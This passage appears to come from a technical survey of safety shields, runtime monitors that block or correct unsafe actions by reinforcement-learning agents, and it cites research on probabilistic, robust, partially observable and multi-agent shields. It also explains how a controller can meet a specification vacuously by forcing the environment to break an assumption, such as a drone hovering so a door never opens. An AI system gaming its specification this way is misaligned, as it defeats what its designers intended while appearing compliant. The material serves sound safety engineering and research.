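| Controller | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 2-stabilizing shield | 00 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield | 00 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

From step 5 on, the 2-stabilizing shield changes every output, even though the controller has recovered. The burst-error shield of Wu and colleagues changes only the controller's two wrong outputs.

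Their method replaces every transition into an unsafe state with a transition to a set of safe states that the controller may have been meant to reach. It does the same for further mistakes made from those sets, so the monitor can handle any number of mistakes in a row. Bloem and colleagues had already mentioned a similar remedy, which resets the counter to $k$ after a second mistake instead of entering fail-safe mode. They kept fail-safe mode because assuming that mistakes are rare makes a shield more likely to exist.

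Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on 27 sets of rules from car engines, brakes, traffic lights, the AMBA arbiter and the common rule patterns. The new shields handled bursts in all 27 cases, while the $k$-stabilizing shields handled them in 13. One of the 13 was the traffic light, where both methods produced a shield with 7 states. In the other 14 cases, all from the arbiter, the $k$-stabilizing shields needed one or two more steps before they could handle another mistake.

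Tracking more possibilities usually made the shields larger. For the pattern with $q$, $p$ and $r$ and a deadline of 12 steps, the number of states rose from 753 to 27,338, and the synthesis time from 6 seconds to more than 23 minutes. The memory needed in hardware rises only from 10 latches to 15. Synthesis was sometimes faster. One combination of four arbiter rules took 473 seconds instead of 3,993, which Wu and colleagues attribute to solving two smaller games first and using their winning regions to start the full game.

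*DCSYNTH* (2017), which presents a synthesis tool, also describes shields with a $k$-step window as unsuitable for bursts of errors. It proposes "conservative" shields, which place no restriction on the controller's outputs. The tool designs these shields to match the controller's output as often as possible, but this is a soft requirement, meaning that it is not guaranteed.

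## Can a shield enforce that something eventually happens?

A shield that keeps play in the winning region checks one action at a time, which is not enough to enforce a liveness property. Suppose a drone is either circling or delivering. While circling, it can fly another round or deliver a package, and after each delivery it circles again. The rule $GF\,\textit{delivered}$ requires it to deliver infinitely often. Both states are winning, because the drone can always go on to deliver. The shield therefore blocks nothing, and the drone can break the rule by circling forever, even though no single round of circling breaks it.

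### Why no largest strategy exists

In a safety game, the strategy "do anything that stays in the winning region" includes every behaviour of every winning strategy. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) proved that only safety games and games equivalent to them have such a largest winning strategy. They studied parity games, which can express any LTL requirement. In a parity game, every state has a number, and the system wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

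The drone example shows why there is no largest winning strategy. One winning strategy lets the drone circle up to ten times before each delivery, another up to eleven, and so on without end. A strategy that includes all of them can never forbid another round, so it also lets the drone circle forever, and it loses. The general proof is similar. If a losing path stays in the winning region, then for each finite beginning of that path, some winning strategy follows it and goes on to win. A strategy that allowed all these beginnings would allow the whole losing path.

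Every shield that enforces liveness must therefore forbid some harmless delays, and its designer has to choose which ones. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) compares winning strategies by the average number or weight of the moves they block. It proves that computing a most permissive strategy by this measure is in NP and coNP.

### Setting a deadline

A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, so the usual fixed-point algorithm can solve the game. The game state must then include a clock. If the drone makes one decision per second, a 30-minute deadline multiplies the number of states by about 1,800. The controller may delay until the remaining time is just enough to meet the deadline in the worst wind. After that, the shield allows only moves that still guarantee the deadline will be met.

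If the deadline is too short, some winning states become losing. The construction of Bernet and colleagues sets a limit that avoids this. Let $n$ be the number of states in which the drone is not delivering. If the drone can win, it can win with a strategy that depends only on the current state. Under such a strategy, play cannot visit the same state twice between deliveries, because the environment could then repeat the loop forever. The drone therefore passes through at most $n$ non-delivering states before it delivers, so with a counter limit of $n$, every winning state stays winning. On a 6-by-6 grid with one delivery cell, $n$ is 35, and the counter increases the game from 36 states to $36 \times 36 = 1{,}296$, plus an error state.

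The resulting shield allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy allows, but it isn't the largest, since a limit of 36 would allow more. Requirements that need several odd numbers also need several counters, and the game can then become exponentially larger than the original. But Bernet and colleagues show that one stored counter value per original state is enough to describe the finished strategy.

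### Relying on exploration

A shield can also block only the moves that make the goal unreachable. It would keep the drone out of a courtyard where the wind would trap it, but it would let the drone circle forever without reaching the goal. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build shields of this kind in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* and point out that these shields keep liveness achievable but do not enforce it.

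This leaves the goal to the agent's exploration. If the drone has a 1% chance of delivering in each round, it circles 1,000 times in a row with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, and circles forever with probability 0. *Follow the STARs* makes the same point for larger models in which every state is reachable from every other. There, a policy that gives every action a positive probability visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield.

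In practice, such visits are extremely rare. If the goal is 20 moves away and the policy picks each correct move with 1% probability, a direct flight has probability $10^{-40}$. Making the policy more random mostly makes the drone wander over the whole map. The argument also fails once the agent stops exploring, because a finished policy that earns more reward by circling may never deliver.

### Steering when progress lags

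The system wins a Büchi game if play visits a set of goal states infinitely often. Admissible shields use such games to end recoveries, but the goal can also be a delivery by a drone. To solve the game, an algorithm works backwards from the goal states to find every state from which the system can force a visit. It discards the other states, along with any from which the environment can force play into them, and repeats this until nothing changes. For $n$ states and $m$ edges, this takes $O(nm)$ time. A shield could then allow only moves that bring the drone closer to its goal. The drone would always deliver, but it could never circle, and the controller would have almost no freedom.

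Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, compute a less restrictive description in the same time. A strategy template consists of three kinds of conditions on the system's moves:

- The system must never make an *unsafe* move.
- It may make a *co-live* move only finitely often. An example is a flight into a zone that the drone must eventually leave for good.
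- A *live group* $H$ is a set of moves that bring progress. If play visits the states where these moves start infinitely often, the system must make a move from $H$ infinitely often, or $GF\,\textit{src}(H) \to GF\,H$.

For the circling drone, the live group contains only the move from circling to delivering. The template doesn't determine how many rounds the drone flies first. In larger games, the algorithm starts at the goal and adds live groups one at a time, each leading into the states it has already covered.

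Templates leave out some winning strategies. Suppose the drone can fly to the customer directly or over a ridge, where the wind either carries it to the customer or blows it back. If the drone tries the ridge first and flies directly only after being blown back, it always delivers. But if the wind carries it to the customer every time, this strategy never uses the direct route, so it violates a template whose live group contains only that route.

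Engineers can often combine templates for several requirements by merging their lists. If the same move is both live and co-live, the lists may conflict, and the algorithm has to compute new templates. This method can miss winning states, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 games that Anand and colleagues tested. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) explains that if both players move at the same time, the system must choose at random among all actions that might bring progress.

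A template restricts infinite runs, so a shield needs a rule for when to act. The shields in *Follow the STARs* work with a policy that gives each action $a$ a probability $\mu(a)$. At each step, the shield computes

$$
\mu''(a) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\
\mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\
\mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to a live group } H,\\
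\mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $c_a$ counts how often the system has taken $a$ in this state, and $c_H$ counts the visits to the starting states of $H$ since the system last made a move from $H$. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

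Suppose the drone's policy delivers with probability 0.1 and circles with probability 0.9, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After ten rounds without a delivery, the probability of delivering is $(0.1+1)/(1+1) = 0.55$. After 170 rounds, the probability of circling would be $0.9/18 = 0.05$, so the shield removes that action and the drone has to deliver. The counter then returns to 0.

From any winning state, the shielded policy satisfies the requirement on every run if the template models the environment as an opponent, and with probability 1 if it models the environment as random. The shield requires the set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities or the rewards. An operator can change $\gamma$ during operation, for instance to send a robot to its charging station sooner when the battery is low.

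A small $\gamma$ preserves more of the policy's reward but makes visits to the goal rarer. For a Büchi goal, the loss in average reward can be made as small as desired, provided that every state is winning and reachable from every other. The experiments compared the shield with simply making the policy more random, using policies trained only for reward on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. At a similar average reward over 100,000 steps, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often. Increasing $\gamma$ led to more visits and less reward, especially when the goal was far from the rewards. The experiments did not test earlier shields because their programs were not accessible, so the results show only that steering works better than undirected exploration.

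### Relying on the environment to cooperate

Some goals are achievable only if favorable conditions recur in the environment. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run after the water gets high but stay off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. High water must also always clear eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, but one can if the mine is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row, because two steps of pumping clear the water.

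Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a part of LTL for specifications of this type:

$$
\Big(\theta^e \land G\rho^e \land \bigwedge_i GF\,J^e_i\Big) \;\to\; \Big(\theta^s \land G\rho^s \land \bigwedge_j GF\,J^s_j\Big).
$$

The left side contains assumptions about the environment $e$, and the right side contains guarantees by the system $s$. On each side, $\theta$ describes the start, $\rho$ restricts single steps, and each $J$ must hold infinitely often. Synthesis takes polynomial time in the size of the game, which avoids the doubly exponential worst case of full LTL, but engineers must fit their rules into this form, and the guarantees depend on the assumptions.

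### Repairing a specification during operation

The mine's original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one rule requires the pump to run at the next step and the other requires it to stay off. Georgescu and colleagues' system checks the assumptions at every step. When it observes a violation, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. For the mine, it can drop the assumption about water and methane.
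2. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it can, the program computes a new shield.
3. If it can't, the synthesis program returns a strategy by which the environment forces a violation. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until a shield exists. The pump then has to run only after high water without methane.

The second test uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the evaluation it falls by two once it reaches 48 units. The repair allows the faster rate and drops the requirement to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest levels, 68 and 92, because the oxygen could run out before the submarine returned. At the faster rate, a full supply of 64 units lasts 32 steps.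 The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a round trip to these levels takes 34 or 46 steps.

All agents trained under the original assumptions and then faced an environment that violated them:

| Test | Controller | Average reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Mine | Learned, with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Mine | Learned, with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
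| Seaquest | Learned, with the original shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | Learned, with a shield repaired in advance | 75.6 | 100% |
| Seaquest | Learned, with the adaptive shield | 58.8 | 100% |

In the mine, the adaptive shield reduced reward only slightly compared with the original one, and the learned controller did much better than the fixed one. The Seaquest rewards varied widely across the five training runs, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

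The success rates measure less than the method's name suggests. In the mine, success means following the repaired rules, which let the water rise while methane is present. In Seaquest, success means only that the oxygen never runs out, so the rate doesn't show whether the submarine kept rescuing divers at the remaining depths. It is also easier to pause an agent in a simulator than a drone in flight.

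Assumptions that something happens "infinitely often" raise another difficulty, because no finite observation can refute them. Even if methane has been present for an hour, it may still clear in the next minute. Georgescu and colleagues' checker can therefore only issue a warning, and does not start a repair.

### Winning by breaking the assumptions

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a system can satisfy a GR(1) specification by making the environment violate an assumption. Suppose a drone must deliver packages through a warehouse door infinitely often, and the specification assumes that the door opens infinitely often. A sensor keeps the door shut while anything hovers in front of it. If the drone hovers there forever, the assumption fails and the drone satisfies its specification without delivering anything. The tank game had the same flaw when the environment moved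 first.

This vacuous success also affects shields because it enlarges the winning region. Suppose the drone drops its only package into a river. It can no longer deliver, but it can still hover in front of the door, so the state after the drop counts as winning. A shield that only keeps play in the winning region would let the drone drop the package.

The system can't abuse the mine's methane assumption in this way, because the pump has no influence on the gas. For the door, engineers can write an assumption that only the environment can break. Strategy templates can express such an assumption if they restrict the environment's moves instead of the system's. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) defines conditional live groups, which require progress only if play visits certain states infinitely often. The assumption could be that if the doorway is clear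 infinitely often, the door opens infinitely often. The drone can't violate this assumption by hovering, so it still has to deliver. The state after it drops the package is therefore no longer winning.

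## What if the environment is random, partly hidden or wrongly modelled?

A safety game doesn't account for probabilities, so a single rare fault can make shielding impossible. Suppose a drone's motors fail on average once in a million steps, and every failure causes a crash. In the game, the environment can choose this failure at any step, so the system loses from every state and the winning region is empty. Yet at one step per second, the drone would fly for about 12 days on average before crashing. Leaving the fault out of the model restores the winning region, but the shield's guarantee then doesn't cover motor failure.

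Könighofer and colleagues describe a compromise for sensors and motors that occasionally fail. The engineer keeps the probabilities in the model and requires only that the risk of a violation stays low.

### Limiting the probability of a violation

Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. With $P(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the recursion is

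$$
x_h(s) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\
0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not unsafe and } h = 0,\\
\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

A probabilistic shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s') \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one allowed action. The computation takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

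In the drone's grid, cell 4A was dangerous because the wind could always force a crash. Suppose the wind diverts the drone with probability 0.05. Flying north from 4A then has a one-step risk of 0.05, while flying east has a risk of 1 because both cells the drone could end up in contain buildings. With $h = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the shield allows north and blocks east.

The horizon is finite because even a tiny risk per step eventually leads to a violation if the system runs forever. The probability that the faulty motors cause a crash is about 0.00002 within 20 steps, but 1 in an endless flight. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) give another reason for a finite horizon in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They estimate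 the probabilities from observations, and the estimation errors accumulate over longer horizons.

A shield with a short horizon can miss a danger that develops slowly. Jansen and colleagues tested a shield with a ten-step horizon on Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots while ghosts chase it. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the player won no games with or without the shield, though the shield improved its score. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to stop the ghosts from encircling the player.

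This may be partly because, to save time, they compute the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results. If one ghost approaches from the left and another from the right, the player could escape either one alone, so both separate risks may be zero even though the player is trapped.

Their shield also uses a relative limit, because in some states every action's risk exceeds a fixed limit. If $r(a)$ is the risk of action $a$ and $r^*$ is the risk of the safest action, a $\delta$-shield allows $a$ when $\delta \cdot r(a) \le r^*$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a safest action of risk 0.02, it allows risks of up to 0.04. The safest action always passes, so the controller always has at least one allowed action. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, like a shield built from a safety game.

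### Four risks of ten percent

Könighofer and colleagues use a small example to show that limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. A system takes four steps, and the probability of a violation over all four must not exceed 0.1. At each step, action A is harmless, while action B causes a violation with probability 0.1.

At every step, a probabilistic shield finds that taking B now and A afterwards gives a risk of exactly 0.1, so it allows B. A controller can therefore take B four times. Its total risk is

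$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.3439 .$$

If 1,000 drones flew this way, about 344 would crash, whereas the limit allows 100.

A policy meets the limit only if it takes B at most once, since taking it twice brings the total risk to 0.19. A shield could enforce this by recording whether the controller has taken B. Könighofer and colleagues object that such a shield restricts the controller because of past risks that did no harm, and that it tends to be conservative and hard to compute. Forbidding B would work here, but in other models a similar ban could leave the controller no action. They therefore accept the shield that evaluates each step without regard to earlier ones, along with its weaker guarantee.

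Jansen and colleagues considered calculating an action's risk by assuming that the controller makes the worst possible choices afterwards. In the four-step example, even A would then fail the test at the start, because three later uses of B carry a risk of 0.271. The shield would block both actions, leaving the controller with no permitted action.

### Limiting the risk of the whole run

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study whether a shield that remembers the past can do better. They adapt correctness and minimum interference to a risk limit. Correctness now means that every controller meets the limit once it is shielded, and minimum interference means that the shield never changes the actions of a controller that would have met the limit anyway. A shield from a safety game has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues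 prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield has both.

The proof needs only five states. Suppose the wind carries a drone into the left or the right street, each with probability 0.5. In each street, the drone can take a safe detour or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. If the overall probability of a crash may be at most 0.5, a controller may use the shortcut in one street but not in both.

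Suppose the drone is in the left street and the controller proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a safe controller that would have taken the detour on the right. If the shield allows it, it must block the shortcut on the right, which interferes with a safe controller that takes the detour on the left. The correct decision depends on what the controller would have done in a street the drone never entered, which the shield cannot observe.

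Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions about the unvisited branches. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the additional risk:

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)\big).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after taking action $a$ in $s$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$. The shield restricts the controller to the safest actions if the next action would raise the total above the limit minus $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the initial state.

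In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1 to the risk, which the shield only just allows. A second B would add another $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays within the limit. But in the two-street example, either shortcut adds only $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so the shield allows both and the drone always crashes.

The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the controller would have taken the greatest possible risks on unvisited branches. It always meets the limit but allows very little. In the four-step example, it allows B only at the last step, after three uses of A. In the two streets, it blocks both shortcuts.

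There is room between these extremes. A shield for the two streets can allow the shortcut on the left and block it on the right, or the reverse. Either version always meets the limit, and neither can allow any additional policy without breaking it. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated. They prove that one always exists, but give no algorithm that computes a complete one in general. Instead, they approach one step by step:

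1. The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. It takes a recorded history and the action that the controller proposed there, and adds permission for that action.
3. It computes the risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow. If this exceeds the limit, it withdraws the new permission.
4. It repeats this for the next recorded action.

The order matters because permitting the left shortcut rules out permitting the right one. Engineers can run the construction offline, on an existing log, or online, on the controller's own experience. The online shield must change only at the end of an episode. If it changed during a flight, it could permit the shortcut in whichever street the drone happened to enter, and the drone would crash every time.

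Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a power-management problem, two drone deliveries and a small corridor with a pit. The controllers in the table pursued reward and ignored safety. Each entry gives the probability of a violation, then the share of actions the shield allowed. The additive $\delta$-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk, not their ratio.

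| Model and limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Small drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

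The additive $\delta$-shield often either blocked every risk or blocked nothing. In the large drone grid, it met the limit and allowed more actions than the new shields, but it does not guarantee this. The online shield needed no log and allowed almost as much as the offline one in three of the four cases. But for a random controller in the small drone grid, neither shield was noticeably more permissive than the zero-risk shield. A random controller rarely repeats a long history, so it gains little from permissions tied to exact histories.

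The new shields are slower and need more memory. The online shield answered 700 to 1,800 queries per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the zero-risk shield, and used up to about 430 MB. Its guarantee also requires the exact transition probabilities.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities. If no motor fails in 100 test flights, the best single estimate of the failure rate is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends up to 3.6%. This interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of bounding an unknown probability. After 10,000 flights without a failure, it extends up to 0.04%.

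*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds shields from such intervals. Its model is a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action. The agent picks an action, and an adversary picks the worst distribution in the set. This is again a two-player game, but the adversary controls only the probabilities, and the outcome is still random.

The calculation starts with an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the risk from each state when the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary picks the worst probabilities. The bound is 1 for unsafe states. For every other state it must satisfy

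$$\beta(s) \ge \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions.

The shield then gives the agent a violation budget, which starts at the permitted risk $p$. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, with $v(s') \ge \beta(s')$. If the current budget is $y$, the shield allows the choice when

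$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,v(s') \le y .$$

In the four-step example, the budget starts at 0.1. If the agent takes B, a violation has probability 0.1 and budget 1. The budget $v$ that remains if no violation occurs must satisfy $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,v \le 0.1$, which leaves nothing for later risks. If the agent takes A, it keeps the full budget. Suppose engineers know only that B fails with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12. The worst case exceeds 0.1, so the agent may not take B with certainty. It may still choose B at random with probability 5/6, because $5/6 \times 0.12 = 0.1$.

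Budgets also avoid the problem of the two streets. The agent starts with a risk budget of 0.5 and must divide it before the wind blows. It can assign 1 to the left street and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. The impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues doesn't apply, because the agent sets in advance how much risk it will take on the branch it doesn't visit. But the controller has to plan its risks, so the method doesn't work with a finished controller that only outputs actions.

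The paper proves that the shield always leaves the agent a permitted choice and is *sound*, meaning that every policy it allows meets the limit for all probabilities in the model. It also proves that the shield is approximately *optimal*. For every safe policy, the shield allows some policy whose expected reward is at most slightly lower, and the difference disappears if $\beta$ is exact. The optimality result requires more conditions, including that the history in the simplified safety model determines the full history. If engineers leave a randomly changing feature, such as the temperature, out of the simplified model, the shield remains sound but may rule out the best safe policy.

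If the intervals are learned from data, they might not all contain the true values, so these results hold only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Sampling alone can't prove that an event never happens, so engineers must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

In the experiments, agents faced two versions each of a media-streaming problem, Pac-Man and a grid with bombs. The learned models used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. When samples were few, shields based on single estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level. The robust shields met that level but earned less at first, and no robust shield existed for the smallest sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proofs are stronger evidence for low violation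 rates than the measurements.

### When the shield cannot observe the exact state

So far, the shield has always had access to the current state. In fog, a drone's sensors may only narrow its position to several cells. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) models such problems as partially observable MDPs, where the agent's observation may fit several states.

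When the environment is partly hidden, a shield can track the belief support, the set of states the system could be in given the actions and observations so far. After each action, it collects every state that the action could have led to and discards those that don't fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is winning.

A belief support can be losing even if each of its states is winning. Suppose the drone can move only north or south, and one cell has a building to the north while another has one to the south. The drone can escape from either cell if it knows where it is, but if it can't tell which of the two it is in, neither move is safe. Uncertainty also makes the problem much larger, since a model with 20 states has more than a million possible belief supports. Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete.

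The shield doesn't need the probabilities. Carr and colleagues use an earlier result that if one probability distribution over a set of states is winning, so is every other distribution over exactly the same states. For a rule that only forbids unsafe states, the model may contain transitions that don't exist, as long as it includes all the real ones. If the system must also be able to reach a goal, the model needs the exact set of possible transitions. Otherwise the shield might let a drone fly towards a passage that exists only in the model.

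Carr and colleagues tested the approach on six grid problems. Without a shield, a learning agent violated the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never did. Giving an agent the belief support without the shield did not make it safe, because the belief support describes where the agent may be now but not what its next action could lead to. In one problem, an agent that could see only two cells in each direction had to evade a faster robot. When the shield blocked moves because the robot might be nearby, the agent could scan the whole grid, which shrank the belief support and made more moves available.

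Delayed observations cause a similar problem. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) explains that playing a safety game with a delay of $d$ steps amounts to choosing each action $d$ steps in advance. Suppose the water tank's sensor reports the level one second late and currently shows 2 litres. If the valve was closed during the past second, the tank may now hold only 1 litre, so the shield has to open the valve if the minimum time allows it. If the valve was open, the tank holds between 2 and 4 litres. The shield must therefore base its decision on both the last observed state and the actions whose effects it hasn't yet observed.

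The algorithm increases the delay step by step and can remove losing states at each step, because a state that is losing with a short delay is also losing with a longer one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes two measures for choosing a replacement action in these shields. The *robustness* of a state is its distance from an unsafe state in the game graph, and its *controllability* is the longest delay under which it remains safe. A shield can prefer actions that lead to states with high values. The tests used the driving simulator Carla, where the shields had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections.

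### When each agent has its own shield

A single shield for several agents needs the state of every agent and must approve their joint action. On a grid with 36 cells, three drones have 46,656 joint positions and four have about 1.7 million. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compares such a centralized shield with factored shields, each of which covers part of the state space. An agent switches shields when it crosses from one part to another. In the paper's experiments, both methods kept the agents safe during learning, and the factored one scaled better with the number of agents.

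According to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), neighbouring shields don't share enough information, so they may block harmless moves across the border between them and leave agents stuck. Dynamic shields address this by merging when their agents come close to each other.

Another approach, called shield decentralization, gives each agent its own shield. Daniel Melcer, Christopher Amato and Stavros Tripakis worked on this problem in 2022. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that splits a centralized shield into local ones. The method starts with one joint action known to be safe in each situation. It then adds actions to each agent's list of allowed actions as long as every combination of listed actions remains safe and each agent can still work out the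 shield's next state from its own observations.

Splitting a shield this way can remove safe behaviour. Suppose two drones wait at opposite ends of a narrow passage, and each can go or wait. A centralized shield forbids only both drones going at once. With separate shields, both drones may enter if both lists contain "go", so one drone's list must contain only "wait", even when the other drone would wait anyway. The same conflict arose with the two streets, where a decision in one place depended on a decision that the shield could not observe.

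*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses assume-guarantee reasoning instead. Each agent's shield relies on promises about the other agents' behaviour, which those agents' shields enforce. In a line of cars, for example, the second car's shield could rely on a promise that the first never brakes harder than a certain limit. To avoid circular promises, an agent may rely only on agents that come earlier in a fixed order. The 2026 paper on contracts checks several sets of promises in advance and lets the agents learn which set earns the most reward. For the narrow passage, one set could give priority to the drone on the left and another to the drone on the right.

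### When the model leaves something out

All these guarantees hold only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Adding intervals, belief supports and delays to the model makes that condition easier to meet but doesn't remove it. For example, an interval for the wind doesn't account for a bird flying into a rotor.

The shield can detect only some omissions from its model. The tank's leak shows up at the next measurement, but a building missing from the map may produce no unusual observation until the drone hits it. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. If the system classifies a wall as open sky, the shield will treat flying into it as safe.

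Wrong probabilities are also hard to detect. Suppose the model gives a 1% risk per step and the true risk is 2%. Over 20 steps, the total risk is about 33% instead of 18%, but you can't tell the difference from a single flight. One precaution is to keep a margin. Heck and colleagues mention a method that learns the model during operation and blocks actions that lead too close to states believed to be unsafe.

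The two fallbacks mentioned earlier for a system outside the winning region, a predefined action and the safest available one, have different weaknesses. The safest available action exists in every state, but after an unexpected event its calculated risk may be meaningless because it comes from the model that has just failed. A predefined action doesn't depend on that calculation, but someone has to consider in advance the circumstances in which it might be used. Landing, for example, is sensible over a field but not over a motorway.

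A fallback may also only delay a failure. Suppose the tank holds 47 litres when the shield detects that water is draining at 3 litres per second. With the valve closed, the tank runs dry in about 16 seconds. Opening the valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, so the tank lasts between 23 and 47 seconds. No valve setting can keep it from running dry, but opening the valve gives the operator more time to shut off the heater or stop the leak.

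## What does a shield do to a learning agent?

A shield can affect how fast an agent learns and which policy it ends up with, because every blocked or replaced action changes the agent's experience.

### Masking unsafe actions

A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm its list of safe actions as a mask, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden. Könighofer and colleagues name two widely used algorithms that have masked versions, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning.

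In PPO, a neural network gives every action $a$ a score $z_a$, and the algorithm converts the scores into probabilities. With a mask, only the safe actions count. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is the list from the shield, the policy becomes

$$
\pi(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}} e^{z_b}} & \text{if } a \in A_{\text{safe}},\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the drone's policy would choose north with probability 0.5, east with 0.3, and south and west with 0.1 each. If the shield blocks north, the other three probabilities double to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

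Deep Q-learning instead estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step with reward $r$ that ends in state $s'$, the algorithm moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The mask has to restrict this maximum as well as the agent's choice of action. Otherwise, the drone might assign a high value to an alley because of a shortcut that the shield always blocks.

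### Crediting a corrected action

With a post-shield, the agent proposes one action and may see the result of another. Suppose the drone proposes north, the shield sends it east, and the reward is −1. In the scheme of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent uses this reward to update its value for east, the action that the drone carried out. They then discuss two ways to update the value for north:

- **Penalize the proposal.** The agent gives north a negative reward of its own, say −10. It learns that north is a bad choice in this cell without ever flying into the building.
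- **Give it the reward of the substitute.** The agent updates north with −1 as well. After enough training, north and east have the same value in this cell, because both make the drone fly east.

An agent that submits a ranked list of actions can make more updates per step. If it submits three actions and all are unsafe, it can update four values, one for each rejected action and one for the shield's substitute.

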